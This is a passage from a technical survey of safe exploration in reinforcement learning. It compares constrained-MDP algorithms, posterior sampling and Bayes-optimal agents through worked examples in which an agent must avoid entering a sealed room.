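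Suppose that a rover in a corridor can stop only at whole metres and must keep its safety value at 0 or above, and that the value changes by at most 1 per metre. If the value at the start is at least 2.5, everything within 2.5 metres is safe. The rover advances to the 2-metre mark and finds that the value there is at least 1.5, so the corridor is safe up to 3.5 metres. At 3 metres it finds that the value is at least 0.6, which isn't enough to guarantee that the 4-metre mark is safe. The rover goes no further, even if the 4-metre mark is safe.

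### Growing a set of safe policies

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies the combined rule to an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead. The agent acts in episodes of H steps and starts afresh after each one. It knows one strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost, c₀, is below the budget.

Several earlier algorithms for this problem were optimistic about cost as well as reward. Their proven bound on total violation of the cost limit grew with √K, where K is the number of episodes. If such an agent's violations totaled 100 units after 10,000 episodes, they might total about 1,000 after a million, even though the average per episode would be smaller.

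Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, records the average reward and cost of each action in each state. Like UCRL2, it allows for a margin of error that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and it adds this margin to both averages. Adding a margin to the reward makes the agent optimistic, and adding one to the cost makes it pessimistic. The algorithm then solves a linear programme to find the best policy that passes the safety test. With high probability, it never uses a policy that exceeds the budget. Apart from logarithms and terms that do not depend on K, its regret grows at most in proportion to

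H³ / (τ − c₀) · √(S³AK)

where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

OptPess-LP doesn't assume that similar actions have similar results. It can learn about a risky action because the budget limits only the *expected* cost, so the agent may take the action occasionally. In the delivery example, the robot can choose its route at random, going past the station one day in five and through the park on the others. Even in the worst case, it averages 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.2 collisions per day. Each trip past the station narrows the range for that route.

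The guarantee is therefore weaker than "zero violation" suggests. Suppose destroying the robot has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 0.01. A policy with a 1% chance of destroying the robot in every episode never violates the constraint, although the robot would probably not survive 100 episodes. The designer can't rule this out by setting the budget to 0, because the known safe policy must have an expected cost strictly below the budget.

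Lowering the budget may not help either. Suppose the known policy never destroys the robot, and the designer cuts the budget from 1% to 0.01%. The main term of the regret bound becomes 100 times as large, so guaranteeing the same average performance takes 10,000 times as many episodes. If the designer replaces each destroyed robot, the budget permits 100 times as many losses over those episodes.

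### Why the agent has to wait at first

Early on, every policy may fail the safety test. Suppose the known safe policy has a cost of 0.2 per episode, the budget is 1, and the margin is still 2. The upper bound on the policy's cost is then 2.2, so it fails even though the designer knows it is safe.

OptPess-LP handles this by relying on information from the designer. It follows the safe policy until the upper bound on that policy's cost falls below 0.6 in this example, the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the budget. That leaves enough room in the budget to try other policies.

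The wait can be extremely long. Consider an environment with ten states, four actions and ten steps per episode, where the safe policy always follows the same route and costs one unit less than the budget. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure over a billion episodes, the agent stays on the safe policy for about 140 million episodes under the paper's formulas. Narrower margins would shorten the wait, but the proof would no longer apply.

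*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves that its algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, needs the safe policy in a number of episodes that grows only logarithmically with K. The algorithm is meant for environments with too many states to count visits to each one. It assumes that a known list of features describes each state and action, and that next-state probabilities depend linearly on these features. In the analysis, the agent also knows the rewards and safety scores in advance and has to learn only where its actions lead.

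OPSE-LCMDP combines an optimistic estimate of reward with a pessimistic estimate of safety multiplied by a weight λ. A higher λ makes the agent more careful. Before each episode, the algorithm uses binary search to find the smallest λ whose policy passes the safety test. If even the largest λ fails, the agent uses the known safe policy.

With high probability, the algorithm never violates the constraint, and its regret over K episodes grows with √K. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for the same kind of environment, by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, allowed some violations and needed computing time proportional to K^H, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 10,000 episodes of four steps each, K^H is 10¹⁶.

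Kitamura and colleagues compared the two algorithms in small simulated environments, the largest of which had 100 states. OPSE-LCMDP never violated the constraint, while the earlier algorithm violated it repeatedly. OPSE-LCMDP stopped using the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes. However, the researchers adjusted the margins by hand, so the tests don't show how long the agent would keep using the safe policy with the margins the proof requires.

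### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm for problems such as steering a robot by camera, where there is neither a short list of states nor a known list of features. SOOPER starts from a cautious policy that the designer trained on recorded data or in a simulator. The agent explores with a second, more ambitious policy. Before taking an action this policy proposes, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the cautious policy's action.

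Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. After more episodes, the agent's model of the environment is more accurate and the estimate may have fallen to 3. The total is then 9, and the agent can take the same action.

The agent trains its ambitious policy inside its own model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would collect from there. It therefore looks for better routes that don't trigger the takeover. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where its model is uncertain. Data from these visits can reveal higher rewards and reduce the pessimistic cost estimates, which makes more policies available.

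Earlier methods often enlarged the safe set before considering reward, so they might perform very badly during that first phase. SOOPER does both at once, which allowed Wendl and colleagues to also limit its losses during learning. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks used to test it. In each task, the environment behaved differently from the one where the cautious policy had trained. SOOPER also did at least about as well on each task as any other method that stayed within the budget.

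In one test, a real remote-controlled race car had to reach a spot behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, the car met the safety constraint throughout learning, and by the end it earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. But this version of SOOPER estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, which doesn't guarantee that the agent's error ranges contain the truth, as the proof assumes. If all the networks miss the same danger, they won't disagree about it, and the agent will have no warning.

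### What the guarantees need

| Algorithm | Safe starting point | Assumptions about the environment | What stays within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeMDP | A set of states | Known moves, smoothly varying safety | Every state the agent visits |
| OptPess-LP | A policy | Few enough states to count, resets | Expected cost of each episode |
| OPSE-LCMDP | A policy | Known features with linear effects, resets | Expected safety score of each episode |
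| SOOPER | A policy | Smooth dynamics, rewards and costs, resets | Expected cost of each episode |

All four guarantees hold only with high probability. They also require the agent to observe the costs or know them in advance. A rover can measure that a slope is getting steeper before it becomes too steep, but a robot with a faulty battery may observe a cost of 0 on every step until the battery explodes.

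The assumption that safety varies smoothly between states excludes dangers that begin abruptly. Turchetta and colleagues say that an agent without prior knowledge can't be sure of visiting only safe states if, for example, the safety value can jump from one state to the next. A glass door and an open doorway may look almost the same in a robot's camera image but differ greatly in safety.

The most important assumption for traps is that the agent is reset between episodes. OptPess-LP, OPSE-LCMDP and SOOPER all start each episode afresh, whatever happened in the previous one, and their proofs depend on this. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets and limiting the probability of reaching particular states as important open problems for SOOPER. An agent that must avoid a trap and cannot be reset faces both problems.

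### How a learner can stay shut inside a small safe set

Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent may never get far from where it started. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a safe set can grow only if data from inside it reduce the agent's uncertainty about what lies outside. Whether this happens depends on how much the agent knows at the start and how strongly it assumes that similar actions have similar results.

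Yang and colleagues varied both in a simulated task where the agent controls an object's position and speed. The agent knew exactly how the object behaved near its resting point, but only roughly how it behaved elsewhere. The agent also had an upper limit on how much the result could change between similar situations. The true value of this limit was 1.73, and assuming a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

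| Radius of the well-known region | Assumed limit | Share of the safe state-action pairs that the agent could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the limit by 10% did no lasting harm, but overestimating it by 16% confined the agent to about 1% of the truly safe space. Underestimating the limit would be more dangerous, because the agent might count unsafe actions as safe. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and gradually lowering it until exploration succeeds, without going below the true value, but in most practical problems the designer can't calculate the true value.

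### Being optimistic about cost as well

Some researchers avoid excessive caution by making the agent optimistic about costs too. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a maze with two paths to a goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but it costs 20 if a guard is there, and the budget is 5. If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so an agent that limits only its expected cost takes it. The study's risk-averse agents instead had to keep the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes within the budget, which only the long path allows.

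A standard risk-averse algorithm learned to take the long path in only six of ten runs, and in only three of ten when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the long path and therefore exploring too little. Their algorithm, ORAC, steers exploration towards actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. It found the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the less frequent one.

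ORAC aims to produce a safe policy by the end of training but doesn't guarantee safety during training. This is reasonable in a simulator, where running into the guard does no real harm. If it meant losing the robot, ORAC would have the same flaw as ordinary optimism, because the agent would be trying actions to find out whether they are as safe as they might be.

Liu and colleagues also offer a compromise for cases where the designer knows that a safe policy exists and what it costs, but not which policy it is. This second algorithm estimates costs optimistically but aims for a stricter budget than the real one, which it relaxes as it learns. With high probability, its total excess over the real budget stays below a fixed limit however many episodes it runs. But this total lets several cautious episodes offset a dangerous one, which makes no sense if the dangerous episode is a catastrophe.

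Sometimes the agent doesn't know the safety threshold either. A self-driving car in a foreign country, for example, may have to work out how much caution the local roads require. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) presents SPOT, an algorithm that estimates the threshold from observations. If the estimate is 5 with a margin of 1, SPOT requires a safety score of 6 in its pessimistic mode and 4 in its optimistic mode.

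Even in pessimistic mode, SPOT uses an optimistic estimate of how safe the agent's policy is. A policy with a true score of 4.5 could pass the stricter test if its estimated score were 6.2. Zuo and He prove that, in both modes, regret and total violation grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. SPOT therefore learns efficiently, but its pessimistic mode lacks OptPess-LP's zero-violation guarantee.

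### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy has proposed an *expanding safety envelope*, a way to enlarge a safe set without assuming smoothness. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment, each paired with a set of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true. An action is safe if it doesn't reduce what the agent can still achieve in the long run. The agent chooses at random among the actions that are safe under every remaining hypothesis. Its observations rule out some hypotheses, so more actions may be safe under all that remain, and the agent repeats the process with the larger set.

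By the end of the process, the agent either has found enough safe actions to work out an optimal policy or has not. Kosoy argues that a computer can feasibly check in advance which will happen, whereas checking whether an agent can learn safely from an arbitrary prior is intractable in general. The proposal is a sketch, and Kosoy left open what regret bounds it would allow. It also relies on the list of hypotheses to connect familiar actions with untried ones, much as SafeMDP relies on smoothness. If the list includes every computable environment, almost any action will be fatal under some hypothesis, and the envelope can't grow.

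Kosoy draws a general maxim from this: be optimistic about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss, and pessimistic about uncertainty that it can resolve only with great loss. The maxim also applies to mistakes that the agent can undo only with great loss. An agent can leave a bad room with an exit 1,000 steps away, so the room isn't a trap, but it makes sense to look for a less harmful way to find out about it than walking in. Kosoy expects this approach to lead to better guarantees than those that depend on the worst possible mistake, such as bounds based on the diameter. The maxim doesn't always give the best decision on average, but Kosoy suggests that it may be a good enough approximation.

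### Looking before entering

In the door example, the agent can resolve the uncertainty with little loss by looking through the window, but going in to find out risks a very large loss. The designer could forbid any policy that might end in the sealed room under any model still consistent with the data.

| Policy | Value in the best case | Could it end in the sealed room? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter at once | 1 | Yes |
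| Look, then enter only if the room is good | 0.9 | No |
| Stay in the hall | 0.6 | No |

The combined rule selects the second policy. Pessimism rules out entering at once, and optimism about the reward gives the agent a reason to look instead of staying where it is. If the room turns out to be sealed, the agent has lost only 0.06 in normalised value by looking. It looks even if the chance of a good room is one in a million, which is a small waste. An expanding safety envelope leads to the same result, although the agent may stay in the hall for a few steps before it happens to look.

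The agent stays in the hall forever if there is no window. It also never enters if the window shows the wrong room 15% of the time, because no number of looks can rule out the sealed room. The designer could instead allow a 5% risk of ending up there. If the errors are independent, an agent that looks twice and enters only if it sees the good room both times has a risk of at most 2.25%.

But an agent with a risk budget may use it for very little gain. With a perfect window and a 5% budget, an agent following the combined rule enters at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise looks first, because this has a best-case value of 0.905, compared with 0.9 for always looking first. The agent accepts up to a 5% chance of permanent loss for a possible gain of 0.005, although it could have avoided the risk entirely by looking.

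## Posterior sampling when some hypotheses predict catastrophe

An optimistic agent in the hall enters the room even if the room has only a one-in-a-million chance of being good, because the agent always plans with the most favourable model. *Posterior sampling* instead picks a model at random, choosing each about as often as it is likely to be true, so the agent seldom acts on an unlikely one.

William R. Thompson proposed posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in 1933 for clinical trials of two treatments. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) report in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that researchers largely ignored it for decades. Companies such as Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

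### One model at a time

The agent starts with a prior over models and repeats four steps.

1. It draws one model at random from its current posterior.
2. It works out the best policy for that model, as if the model were certainly true.
3. It follows this policy for a fixed period, such as an episode.
4. It updates its posterior with what it observed.

Russo and colleagues illustrate posterior sampling with three gambling machines. The agent has won 600 of 1,000 pulls on A, 400 of 1,000 on B and two of five on C. It draws a payout probability for each machine from its posterior and pulls the machine with the highest draw. It therefore pulls A 82% of the time, C 18% and B almost never. These are also the probabilities that each machine is the best, given the data. UCB1 would pull C for certain, and would do so about 140 times in a row if C kept winning 40% of the time.

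The agent has to keep each draw for a while. Suppose it starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has a reward. If it redraws on every step, it keeps changing direction, and the number of episodes it needs doubles with each step added to the distance to the reward. If it keeps one draw for a whole episode, it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is in that episode.

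### The case for preferring it to optimism

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, compared posterior sampling with optimism in environments that restart after every H steps. Averaged over the prior, the regret of posterior sampling is at most about twice the bound proven for any optimistic algorithm whose proof follows the standard pattern, including UCRL2.

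The proof relies on the sampled model and the true environment having the same probability distribution, given the data. The best policy for the sample therefore achieves, on average, the same value in the sample as the best policy for the true environment achieves there. If the agent receives less reward than its sample predicts, the shortfall comes from errors in the sample, and the new data help to correct them. The argument for optimism is similar, except that here the sample has to be favourable enough only on average.

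Posterior sampling can also do much better than optimism. UCRL2 adds a margin of error to each state-action pair separately, so its optimistic model combines the favourable end of every margin. Osband and Van Roy show the effect with a single action that leads at random to one of many states, half with a reward of 1 and half with a reward of 0, so the action is worth 0.5 on average. After 1,000 episodes, UCRL2's estimate was far too high when there were many states, while posterior sampling's estimates remained stable.

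Osband and Van Roy (2017) proved that the expected regret of posterior sampling grows at most in proportion to H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, T steps and episodes of H steps. The best previous bound for any algorithm was HS√(AT). With 100 states, the new bound is ten times smaller, and it guarantees a given average regret per step after 100 times fewer steps.

In their main experiment, the agent had to move right at every step along a chain of up to 100 states. Posterior sampling found the best policy in all ten runs at each chain length. Even on fairly short chains, it learned many orders of magnitude faster than UCRL2.

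Posterior sampling has a smaller advantage over a well-tuned algorithm. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 100 out of 1,000 items at a time. Posterior sampling had a regret of 82, compared with 1,277 for a version of UCB1. But removing UCB1's exploration bonus reduced its regret to 102, so most of the difference came from UCB1 exploring too much.

None of these results involves a permanent loss, because the agent can always start again. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Kone and Jamieson, 2026) also assumes restarts. Its algorithm draws models until it finds one in which the policy it currently favors isn't the best, then uses that model to guide exploration. Only the policy it finally recommends is evaluated, so mistakes during exploration carry no penalty.

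Without restarts, the proofs need more prior knowledge. Fruit and colleagues point out that the proofs require a limit on how much better one starting state can be than another, and that this limit must hold in every model the agent might draw. Most priors that express little knowledge probably provide no such limit.

### Why the size of a loss has no influence

Posterior sampling chooses each action with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, regardless of how bad the action would be if it isn't.

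*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the consequences. A safe machine always pays 0.99. Among 100 other machines, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one pays. In every model a Thompson sampling agent might draw, one of these machines pays 0.01 more than the safe one, so the agent never pulls the safe machine while searching. It tries about 50 machines on average before it finds the best, so its regret over 100 pulls is about 50. An agent that averaged over all the hypotheses would stick with the safe machine and have a regret of 1.

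The agent would make the same choices if the bad machines cost it 1,000,000 instead of paying nothing. A model in which a machine is ruinous does not affect the agent's choice in a round when it has drawn a different model.

### Repeated draws at the door

The door example has two models to draw from. The table gives the normalised value of each plan under each model, and the average if the models are equally likely.

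| Plan | Good room | Sealed room | Average at p = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay in the hall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Look, then do whatever is best | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The agent enters if it samples the model with the good room and stays if it samples the one with the sealed room. It never looks first, although looking is the best plan on average, because each model specifies what is behind the door. Under any single model, looking would only lose a step's reward.

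The agent enters with probability p at each draw. Staying teaches it nothing about the door, so p remains the same, and the probability that the agent is still in the hall after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Draws | Probability of having entered if p = 0.01 | Probability of having entered if p = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 459 | 99% | Almost 100% |

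If p is 0.01, the agent has a 99% chance of having entered the room after 459 draws, and the room has a 99% chance of being sealed. If the agent keeps each draw for 44 steps, which cover 99% of the weight of its future rewards at a discount factor of 0.9, 459 draws take about 20,000 steps.

The delay still helps. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that redraws on every step has an expected value of about 0.30, compared with 0.01 for the optimist, which enters at once. But both do worse than staying in the hall, which is worth 0.6.

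With many doors, even the delay disappears. Suppose the hall has 100 doors, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to a good room. The first model the agent draws has a 63% chance of containing at least one good room. If it does, the agent walks through a door that is 99% likely to lead to a sealed room.

Posterior sampling's failure to seek information is a general weakness. Russo and colleagues describe a problem in which one of many machines always gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Another action gives a reward of at most 1/2 but reveals which machine is the good one. Posterior sampling never takes this action, because it isn't the best action in any model. With 1,000 machines, the agent therefore needs about 500 tries on average to find the machine it could have identified in one step. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) proposes an algorithm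 that also accounts for how much the agent would learn from an action, and shows that it can greatly outperform posterior sampling on problems like this.

### What posterior sampling guarantees in general environments

Leike and colleagues studied posterior sampling in environments of any kind, including ones with traps. Their agent draws a hypothesis from a list, which may be infinite, and acts on it long enough to cover nearly all the weight of its future rewards before drawing again. They proved that if the true environment is on the list, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value available *from its current position* shrinks to zero.

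Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that the probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the policy that is best there. The agent also draws false models in which some other policy would do better. It tries that policy, finds out that the model was wrong and discards the model. In the hall, however, the agent can discard the model in which the room is good only by entering the room and getting locked in.

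The guarantee allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as their probability shrinks to zero. In an example from Leike and colleagues, a path is always closed, but for every number k the agent considers a hypothesis that the path opens after step k. Each failed attempt rules out only the hypotheses in which the path should already have opened, so the agent keeps trying forever. Posterior sampling therefore isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal, although Cohen and colleagues list it among the agents that are.

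For regret measured from the start, they needed a further condition, *recoverability*:

max over π of | E\*[V\*(hₜ)] − E^π[V\*(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here V\*(hₜ) is the best value available after the history up to step t. E\* is the average of that value if the agent has followed the optimal policy so far, and E^π is the average if it has followed policy π. The condition requires that, however badly the agent has behaved, switching to the optimal policy eventually recovers almost everything. If the condition holds and the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow too fast, the regret of posterior sampling grows more slowly than time.

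A sealed room violates the condition because entering it on the first step permanently lowers the agent's best available value from 0.6 to 0. Posterior sampling eventually enters and then loses 0.6 on every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

With a fixed discount factor, even an environment without traps can fail to meet the condition. If the way back from a bad room always takes 100 steps, the agent always loses the same share of its value. The condition is easier to meet if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time, because the walk back then matters less and less.

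### Risk-averse and safety-constrained versions

As a simple remedy, Russo and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose expected reward, averaged over the whole posterior rather than computed from the sampled model alone, reaches some minimum. If the designer applies this rule to long-run value and sets the minimum at 0.5, the agent can't enter when p is 0.01, so it stays in the hall, but it still never looks.

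Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the agent draw several models at once and score each action by its lowest value among them. This score estimates the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst 1 − α share of cases, where the designer chooses the risk level α. In the version they analyse for bandit problems, the agent draws about 1/(1 − α) models. When α is 0 it draws one, which is ordinary posterior sampling, and when α is 0.9 it draws ten.

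This agent enters the door only if all ten models contain the good room. If p is 0.01, the probability of this is one in 10²⁰ each round, which is negligible. If p is 0.5, it is one in 1,024, so the probability that the agent has entered reaches 99% after about 4,700 rounds. With ordinary posterior sampling, it would reach 99% after only seven. The new rule delays the gamble but doesn't prevent it, and the agent still doesn't look first because its plans don't account for what it would learn.

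Wang and Zhou deliberately keep the remaining randomness in the draws to make the agent explore. They argue that an agent following the exact risk-averse policy would only exploit what it knew.

Other recent methods apply CVaR to the spread of an action's payouts instead of to uncertainty about the model. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (2026) is about finding the machine with the best risk-adjusted payouts. That goal suits a gambler who dislikes large losses, but the gambler still has to pull a machine to learn how bad its worst payouts are.

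*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses a CVaR score for planning and adds an exploration bonus proportional to t^(1/4)/√n, where t counts all trials and n counts trials of the action in question. An action tried once gets ten times the bonus of one tried 100 times. As with UCB1, the bonus for a neglected action keeps growing. This is harmless in a planner's simulations, but an agent that chose its real actions this way would eventually try every action.

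*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, requiring a policy to stay within its cost budget, less a small margin, in every model the agent has sampled. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws these models once at the start and adjusts them as data come in. Among the policies that meet the safety requirement, it picks the one with the highest reward under its average model.

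The veto works if at least one of the models is close to the truth. If a single draw has probability q of being close, the number of draws needed to leave only a probability δ that none is close is

M = log δ / log(1 − q)

With q and δ both at 1%, M is again 459. Suppose the room in the door example had a 1% chance of being sealed. A set of 459 models would have a 99% chance of including one in which the room is sealed, and in that case the agent would not enter without looking. Because the agent keeps the same set, the risk doesn't build up as it would with repeated draws. SBSRL also requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of information, as long as some safe policy can do so. In the hall, this would give the agent a reason to look.

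Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on two simulated pendulum swing-up tasks. It stayed within the safety limit throughout and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. They also had a real remote-controlled car learn to drive around a stack of tyres. SBSRL improved on the car's starting policy and remained safe, while the version that checked only the average model scored worse on collisions. But for the car they used a set of neural networks trained on recorded drives, which the proof doesn't cover.

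Like SOOPER, SBSRL needs a safe starting policy and restarts, and it limits only the expected cost. Its proof can also require a very large number of models, although far fewer were enough in the experiments.

Leike and colleagues describe a case in which ordinary posterior sampling behaves much more sensibly. If the agent's list of hypotheses includes their average as a separate hypothesis, the designer can give that average nearly all of the prior probability. In the door example, with p at 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and 99% of the prior on the average, the agent looks through the window after 99% of first draws and enters without looking after only about 0.5%. It is careful because it almost always acts on the average, and the remaining risk comes from the other draws.

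## Bayes-optimal exploration and its dependence on the prior

A *Bayes-optimal* agent plans with all its models at once, weighting each by its probability, whereas an optimist plans with its most favourable model and a posterior-sampling agent plans with one model drawn at random. The Bayes-optimal plan also accounts for what the agent will learn and how it could use that knowledge. By definition, no other policy has a higher average reward over the prior. Kosoy considers approximating this policy the only obvious thing to ask of an agent that may encounter traps.

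### Beliefs as part of the state

The state in an ordinary Markov decision process describes where the agent is, and in a *Bayes-adaptive* one it also describes what the agent believes. An agent that stands in the hall and thinks the room equally likely to be good or sealed is in a different state from one that stands in the same spot but has seen through the window that the room is sealed. Looking through the window is therefore an action that changes the agent's state, just as walking is.

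The value of being in state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = max over a of { (1 − γ) · r(s, a, b) + γ · E[V(s′, b′)] }

where r(s, a, b) is the reward that the agent expects from action a given its belief, s′ is the next state, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from the next observation. E is the average over everything the agent might observe. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that this enlarged problem contains no unknown probabilities, so the agent could in principle solve it by planning alone.

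This equation has no exploration bonus like the one UCB1 needs. Information matters only through V(s′, b′), because a better-informed agent can choose better actions later. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the *value of information* as the increase in expected return that an agent gains from what it has learned. Watching television may teach an agent a great deal, but that information has no value if it doesn't help the agent get more reward.

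In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a reward of 21. Crawling to a neighbouring bush costs 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to the future, it checks the bush, because it can return to the weed if it finds nothing. If it cares mostly about the present, it stays and eats. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example of a racing driver who brakes a few times at the start to find out how slippery the track is. This slows the first run but makes later ones faster.

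### The door example solved

The learner in the hall has three plans worth considering. Staying for one step and deciding later never helps, because staying teaches it nothing.

| Plan | Normalised value |
| --- | --- |
| Stay forever | 0.6 |
| Look, then do whatever is best | 0.9 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6) = 0.54 + 0.36p |
| Enter at once | p |

A Bayes-optimal agent stays if p, the probability that the room is good, is below 1/6, looks if p is between 1/6 and about 0.84, and enters without looking if p is higher.

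At the upper limit, the agent accepts about a 16% risk of permanent confinement to save a single step. Looking first lowers its expected return by 0.1 if the room is good and raises it by 0.54 if the room is sealed. The limit is this high because, at a discount factor of 0.9, one step is worth a tenth of the agent's entire future. At 0.99, a step matters less, and the agent enters without looking only if the risk is below 1.7%.

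The agent becomes more careful if the sealed room is worse.

| Reward per step in the sealed room | Highest risk at which the agent enters without looking |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 15.6% |
| −1 | 6.1% |
| −30 | 0.33% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.00001% |

With a reward of −30, p has to be above 0.997. The same change would not affect an optimist or posterior sampling. But a Bayes-optimal agent is only as careful as its reward function makes it. If the designer gives a robot's destruction a reward of 0, the agent will treat it as no worse than standing idle.

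High stakes can also keep an agent from looking at all. Suppose p is one half and the window shows the wrong room 15% of the time, independently on each look. If the sealed room gives 0, the agent looks once and enters if it sees the good room, with a 15% risk of being wrong. If the sealed room gives −30, the agent would enter only after seeing the good room four more times than the sealed one. It would lose more by looking that many times than it could expect to gain, so it stays in the hall without looking.

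A designer can state the task as a rule instead of putting a number on the harm. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the agent maximises the probability of satisfying a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements about what must always or eventually happen. The designer has to choose the formula with care. If it requires the agent to reach the good room and never enter the sealed one, entering at once and looking first both succeed with probability p. The agent then has no reason to look, because ending up in the sealed room and staying in the hall count equally as failures.

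### When seeing the reward has a price

An optimistic agent can also do badly where nothing is dangerous, because it won't give up reward for information. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts near the left end. It always receives the reward for a coin it collects, but it sees the amount only if it has first pushed a button, which gives a negative reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent needs to push it at some point to find out which coin is larger.

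An optimist assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible. It never sees the reward it receives, so it never corrects this estimate and collects the nearer, smaller coin forever. The usual defence of optimism, that a mistaken optimist soon discovers its error, therefore fails here. Posterior sampling also fails if pushing the button isn't part of the best policy in any model.

A Bayes-optimal agent can work out whether pressing the button is worthwhile. Suppose it knows that one coin gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.1, and it can press the button to learn which is which, at a loss of 0.2 reward. Guessing earns 0.55 per episode on average, while knowing which coin is better earns 1. If the agent expects even one more episode and doesn't discount it much, it should press the button once and never again.

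Parisi and colleagues propose a method that needs no prior. At intervals, the agent heads for whichever state-action pair it has tried least often, regardless of the reward it expects there. They tested the method in several small simulated environments with different obstacles to seeing rewards, repeating each test 100 times. Only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. But an agent that tries everything would also enter the sealed room, and the proof that the method works assumes a communicating environment.

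In a follow-up, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider rewards that the agent can never see. In their example, one action leads to gold, a second to a snake, and a third to either a treasure chest or a snake, but the agent never sees the result of the third. It eventually assumes the worst about that action and takes the gold. The algorithm learned faster than the 2024 method on more than four dozen benchmarks. However, the agent becomes pessimistic about an action only after trying it often enough to conclude that it won't see the result, which is too late if the action is fatal.

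### When exploration is no longer worth it

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as long as it expects to gain from it. Cohen and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions. The first always gives 0.5. The second either never gives anything, which has a prior probability of one half, or gives 1 on every step from some unknown step onwards. The probability that it pays from the very first step is one quarter. If the agent tries the second action once and returns to the first if it gets nothing, the value at a discount factor of 0.9 is

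0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

Never trying the second action is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore at first.

Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and again gets nothing. The probability that the action will start giving reward later is now about 1%, and another try is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 9%. Even on generous assumptions, trying again is worth about 0.455, so the agent takes the 0.5 from then on and would never discover that the second action had started giving reward at step 1,000.

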